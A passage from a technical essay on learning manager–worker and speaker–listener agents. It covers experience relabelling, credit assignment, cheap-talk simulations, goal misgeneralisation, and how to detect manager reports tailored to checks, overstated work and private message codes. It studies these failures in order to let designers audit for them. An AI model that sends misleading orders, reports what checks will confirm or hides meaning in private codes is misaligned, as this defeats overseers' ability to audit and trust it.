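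Pretraining the worker doesn't always solve the problem. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested HIRO, a system that trains the manager and worker together, on simulated four-legged robots. For comparison, they also trained a worker on random goals for two million steps, froze it, and then trained the manager. The frozen worker did better than HIRO's at gathering apples, a task that stays much the same throughout, but worse at the harder navigation tasks, which need different skills at different stages. A worker can practise the later skills only if it keeps learning after it reaches those stages.

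### Relabelling past orders

A worker that keeps learning makes the manager's past experience unreliable. Many systems store experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly because collecting new experience is slow. But the buffer records how an earlier version of the worker responded to the manager's orders, and the current version might respond differently.

In the earlier example, the worker covers 80% of any distance it is told to go, and the task requires 10 metres. The buffer contains one transition in which the manager ordered "12.5", the worker moved 10 metres, and the reward was 0. If the worker has since learned to cover the full distance, the same order would now earn −6.25, but a manager trained on the unmodified record would learn that it earns 0.

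HIRO replaces the stored order with one that would make the current worker repeat the recorded actions. It scores each candidate order g by

score(g) = −½ · Σ (recorded action − current worker's action under g)²

and keeps the candidate with the highest score. There are ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually occurred, and eight random ones close to that change. In this example there is one step, and the action is the distance moved. With the improved worker, "12.5" scores −½ × (10 − 12.5)² = −3.125 and "10" scores 0, so HIRO changes the record to "10". If the worker still covered only 80%, "12.5" would score 0 and "10" would score −2, and the record would stay as it was.

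*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) relabels experience by storing each transition with its original goal and again with others, such as the goal the agent had reached by the end of the episode. A failed attempt at one goal can then serve as a successful attempt at another. The method relies on goals influencing the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. This is true for a worker but not for a manager, because the worker is part of the manager's environment and would have acted differently if given a different goal.

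The table shows which order each method puts in the manager's record, and whether that order would make the current worker move 10 metres.

| Method | Worker still covers 80% | Worker now covers the full distance |
|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | "12.5", correct | "12.5", out of date |
| HIRO | "12.5", correct | "10", correct |
| Hindsight | "10", wrong | "10", correct |

Hindsight relabelling therefore favours the honest order even when that order doesn't work. If the worker hasn't improved, the manager would expect 0 from ordering "10" but get −4. HIRO keeps the exaggerated order for as long as exaggerating gives the manager a better result.

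Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters. Nachum and colleagues found that HIRO did quite well without relabelling in the easier tasks but benefited significantly from it when the robot had to push a block out of its way or into a chasm. When they relabelled the worker's stored experience with random goals, learning was faster at first, but performance soon levelled off, perhaps because the worker then had to learn almost every conceivable goal. In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), both HIRO's method and hindsight relabelling sped up learning in a U-shaped maze, and HIRO's did better. That comparison covers one task and about five runs per method. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) compares three ways of choosing the substitute goal in hindsight relabelling.

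Outdated experience can also make training miss the manager's best policy. It shows up as a difference between the return the manager estimates for an order and the average return the current worker gets from it. Relabelling stored orders also makes a manager harder to audit, because the buffer then contains orders the manager never sent. A designer who wants to measure honesty needs a separate log of the original orders.

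### Correcting old messages

The same problem affects a listener that learns from old messages. Suppose a speaker used to send "3" when the target was blue and now sends "5". The buffer still contains episodes in which the listener saw "3" and the target was blue, so the listener keeps learning a code the speaker no longer uses.

Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, proposed a correction they call "Orwellian". It replaces the old message in the listener's record with the one the speaker's current policy would send given the same observation. In this example, "3" becomes "5". The speaker's own record keeps "3", because the speaker has to learn from the message it actually sent.

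Ahilan and Dayan tested the correction on the landmark game with five landmarks and a shared reward. Without the correction, two standard methods earned about as much as a pair of agents that reliably reached only four of the five landmarks. With it, both methods reached all five more often. In 20 runs of one method, performance often jumped suddenly from the four-landmark level to the five-landmark level. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that when the speaker found a better message, the listener could now adapt quickly enough that the speaker didn't unlearn it first. The correction also helped when a quarter of the messages were lost at random.

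In a chain of command, if a middle manager's message depends on the one it received, the program must correct the top message first, then work out what the middle manager would now send. The method also assumes that messages don't directly affect the environment. In a feudal system, the message sets the worker's reward too, so the program would have to recalculate that reward.

### Credit in long runs

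Even with up-to-date experience, a manager may not learn which of its orders mattered. Zhang calls one form of this problem "credit diffusion". When a whole team shares one final reward and training spreads the credit evenly, the signal about any single decision gets harder to distinguish from noise as the run lengthens.

A simple model can estimate how many runs a designer would need to detect the gain from getting one order right. Suppose a run contains n orders whose results vary independently, each with a standard deviation equal to that gain. To detect the gain at twice the standard error, the designer would need about 8n runs with the good version of the order and 8n with the bad one, or about 80 of each for 10 orders and 800 of each for 100. Zhang offers credit diffusion as an informal observation, without a proof or a rate.

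One remedy is a counterfactual baseline, which compares the team's return with what it would have been on average if one agent had acted differently and the others had not. It could in principle be applied to single messages, but few researchers have done so. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, two assign a training signal to individual messages, and only one estimates what would have happened with a different message. (Zhang selected the collection by hand, so these counts don't measure the whole field.)

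Here too, the false premise is that training finds the best policy. A misleading order that lowers the return slightly could persist because the loss is too small to distinguish from noise. A designer can look for such orders by returning to the same point in many runs, changing one order, and comparing the returns. If the change makes a consistent difference but the manager's preference between the two orders barely moved during training, then training did not assign credit to that decision.

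### Alternatives that were never tried

More data doesn't help if the manager never tries the alternative. Suppose an orchestrator handles easy jobs alone and delegates every hard one. It solves 90% of jobs when it works alone and 50% when it delegates. Delegation could look harmful just because the delegated jobs are harder. If the orchestrator would solve 30% of the hard jobs alone, delegating raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and if it would solve 60% alone, delegating lowers the rate by 10. Its records fit both cases because it has never tried a hard job alone.

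Zhang raises this problem about creating sub-agents, again as an informal observation. Random trials of the alternative would solve it. For example, a designer could stop the orchestrator from delegating in a random 5% of hard jobs. After 1,000 hard jobs, the 50 without delegation would give an estimate of the effect of delegating with a standard error of about 7 points, which is enough to distinguish a gain of 20 points from a loss of 10.

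The same applies to the content of an order. If a manager always sends a worker to the red landmark to open a door, the manager's experience includes no evidence of what the order "open the door" would have earned. Branching, as in E3-ORCH, provides that evidence.

### Cheap talk between learning agents

The cheap-talk theory describes equilibria but not whether learning agents reach them. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated Crawford and Sobel's game with two independent reinforcement learners. The sender saw one of six states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and chose one of six messages. The receiver saw only the message and chose one of 11 actions. Neither remembered earlier rounds. The sender's ideal action was higher than the receiver's by b, which plays the same role as d in the effort example. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations for each value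 of b they tested between 0 and 0.5.

The learners almost always ended up at or near an equilibrium, and their messages became less informative as b grew. When b was between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. They conveyed substantial information unless babbling was the only equilibrium.

The learners did less well when the gap between their interests, b, was smaller. With states 0.2 apart, a sender that the receiver believes loses b² by telling the truth and (0.2 − b)² by claiming the next state up. Lying is better for the sender only if b is above 0.1, so full honesty is an equilibrium below that. But the learners were fully honest only when b was almost zero. By about 0.05, they had already dropped to the equilibrium that becomes the best one only above 0.1. More exploration brought them closer to the most informative equilibrium.

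In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less, and the sender more, than if the receiver had ignored every message. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions.

The argument that outcome-based rewards encourage honesty fails here partly because the receiver has interests of its own and partly because the learners don't always find the best available communication code. In a small game, a designer can calculate the equilibria and compare them with the learned code. In a larger game, the designer can freeze one agent and retrain the other. If the retrained agent gets noticeably more reward, the pair had not reached an equilibrium.

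### Exploration and exaggeration

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a version in which only the sender learns. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it as well as possible. They found that a sender can learn to exaggerate even when both agents want the same thing.

The cause is exploration. Suppose the state is equally likely to be any of 21 values from 0 to 1, and the sender reports it truthfully except that it sends a random message a fraction ε of the time. The receiver's best response to message m is

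y(m) = (1 − ε)·m + ε/2

With ε = 0.1, the message "0.10" produces an action of 0.14, because the receiver allows for the chance that the message was random. The message "0.05" produces 0.095. A sender that sees 0.10 therefore does better to send "0.05". A sender that sees 0.05 does better to send "0", and one that sees 0 has no lower message to send. The lowest states end up sharing one message, and the highest states share another.

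None of the 1,000 simulations with shared interests ended in full honesty, even those that started with an honest sender. Runs that began with babbling still achieved 98.0% to 99.5% of the benefit of full honesty, and runs that began with an honest sender achieved 98.5% to 99.7%. Babbling broke down because the receiver responded at once to any slight pattern in the messages. When exploration declined very slowly, the sender nearly always learned to be fully honest.

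When the sender wanted a higher action than the receiver did, learning never settled. Calvano and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the conflict exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, provided that long-run exploration is small enough. In the simulations, the sender used the same message for the highest states. In each lower state, it learned to send a higher state's message, and its old message fell out of use until the sender adopted it in another state. Although the meanings of the messages kept changing, at any moment they revealed more than in the most informative equilibrium, and both agents earned more.

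These messages are informative, but their meanings change during training. The receiver understands them only because it always knows the current code. A worker that learned more slowly than its manager might not keep up, and Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would then be less informative. A log of old messages would also be hard to interpret, because the code may have changed since they were sent. A designer can detect this drift by recording what each message stands for at several points in training.

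Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled when b was between 0.1 and 0.3, although Calvano and colleagues' theorem rules this out above 0.1 with six states. The difference may arise because Condorelli and Furlan's receiver also has to learn, but the two sets of simulations differ in other ways too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents the theory of cheap talk as answering questions that practitioners otherwise answer by experiment. For learning agents, the theory seems to answer fewer of these questions than the paper suggests, because the outcome also depends on how each side learns.

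### Goals that match the pay only in training

In the cases so far, training has pushed the manager towards higher reward without getting it to the maximum. A manager can also learn a goal that earns full reward in training but leads it away from the rewarded behaviour afterwards. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose the target in every training episode is the largest landmark. A manager that names the target and one that names the largest landmark send the same messages and receive the same reward, so training does not favour either. Both have a match rate of 1. If the target is later a small landmark, the second manager still names the largest one and competently directs the worker to it. This order is inaccurate, though it is sincere if the manager's own estimates favour reaching the largest landmark.

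Upward reports can have the same problem. If a designer checks every report during training, a manager that reports the truth behaves identically to one that reports whatever the check will confirm. They differ only once some results go unchecked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers a similar explanation, among others, for overstated work.

The incentive argument assumes that training finds the best policy, which in this case is true in the training situations but not in new ones. Longer training on the same situations won't help, since both policies already earn the maximum reward there, even though they have different goals. The designer has to add situations where the possible goals lead to different choices, such as episodes with a small target or failures that the usual check can't detect. This works only for alternative goals the designer has thought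 of.

### Dispositions from earlier training

A language model starts with habits from its earlier training on text and then on following instructions, and it may keep them whatever the new payment rule favours. These habits can make it either more honest or less honest than its incentives imply. Fable 5's generosity in Malenfant's game and some models' readiness to cheat on request in the die-roll experiment may both be such habits.

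Training may leave such habits in place because it can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. Suppose a model makes a false report in one attempt out of 10,000 and trains with GRPO in groups of eight. Only about one group in 1,250 contains a false report, so even a rule that rewards lying would take a long time to teach the model to lie. Similarly, a model that never admits failure won't learn to do so from a rule that rewards admissions, because it never earns the reward.

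In many systems, the payment rule appears only in the model's instructions and had no part in its training. The incentive argument then applies only if the model tries to maximise its pay and can work out how. The poorly chosen token budgets in Sreenivas and Larson's test suggest that it may not be able to work out how.

A model that tells the truth under a truthful rule may therefore be responding to the rule or following a habit. A designer can separate the two by also testing a rule that favours a false answer. Suppose only the manager knows that a worker succeeds 30% of the time, and it has to forecast the worker's next attempt. Under the quadratic score, its best forecast p is 0.3. Now suppose it instead earns

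1 − |p − z|

where z is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected score is 0.7 − 0.4p. An honest forecast of 0.3 earns 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 0 earns 0.70.

A model that answers 0.3 under the quadratic score and 0 under the second rule is maximising its expected score. If it answers 0.3 under both, it is either honest by habit or unable to work out that the second rule favours 0, and asking it to calculate the expected scores would help to show which. If it answers 0.8 under both, it overstates the worker's chances regardless of the scoring rule. A test that used only the quadratic score could not distinguish a model that maximises its expected score from one that is honest by habit.

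### One model in both roles

In language-model systems, the manager and its workers are often the same model with different instructions. Wu and colleagues, who trained both roles together, argue that freezing the workers during training can create a mismatch if the model later takes both roles. The manager would have learned to direct an older version of the model and would then have to direct the updated one.

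Sharing a model between manager and worker probably makes orders easier to understand, since the same network writes and interprets them. But it doesn't guarantee that the worker will follow them, as the duplicated threads in ThreadWeaver showed.

Sharing one model between manager and worker may also make private codes easier to form. When the two are separate models and the manager starts to use "red" for blue, the worker goes to the wrong place and both lose reward, which discourages the change. In a single model, the update that changes how it writes "red" may also change how it reads the word. The new usage then doesn't reduce reward, although an outsider would misunderstand it. This is a conjecture, and it would apply mainly to long training with no outside reader.

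Wu and colleagues train with a penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed reference model in both roles. This should discourage unusual wording, which the reference model would rarely produce, but it is less likely to prevent ordinary words from acquiring a second meaning.

Simple games give some evidence about what keeps messages readable. Condorelli and Furlan had to renumber the messages from each run before they could compare codes, because nothing in their game tied a message to a particular state. Calvano and colleagues also tried versions with a natural vocabulary, in which each message has an obvious literal meaning. They either slightly penalized the sender for departing from that meaning or included some receivers that took every message literally. The sender learned much the same pattern of communication as before, but used the natural vocabulary.

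This suggests that a designer could keep orders readable by occasionally replacing the usual worker with one that has not trained with the manager. But the games use only a few symbols, and a paragraph of text has far more room for hidden meaning. If messages are read in their ordinary sense, a private code breaks the premise that a worker pursues whatever the message names. To look for a private code, a designer can give the manager's orders to an outside worker that follows plainly written instructions equally well. If the usual worker succeeds much more often than the outside worker on the manager's orders, those orders probably contain information that only the manager and its usual worker can interpret.
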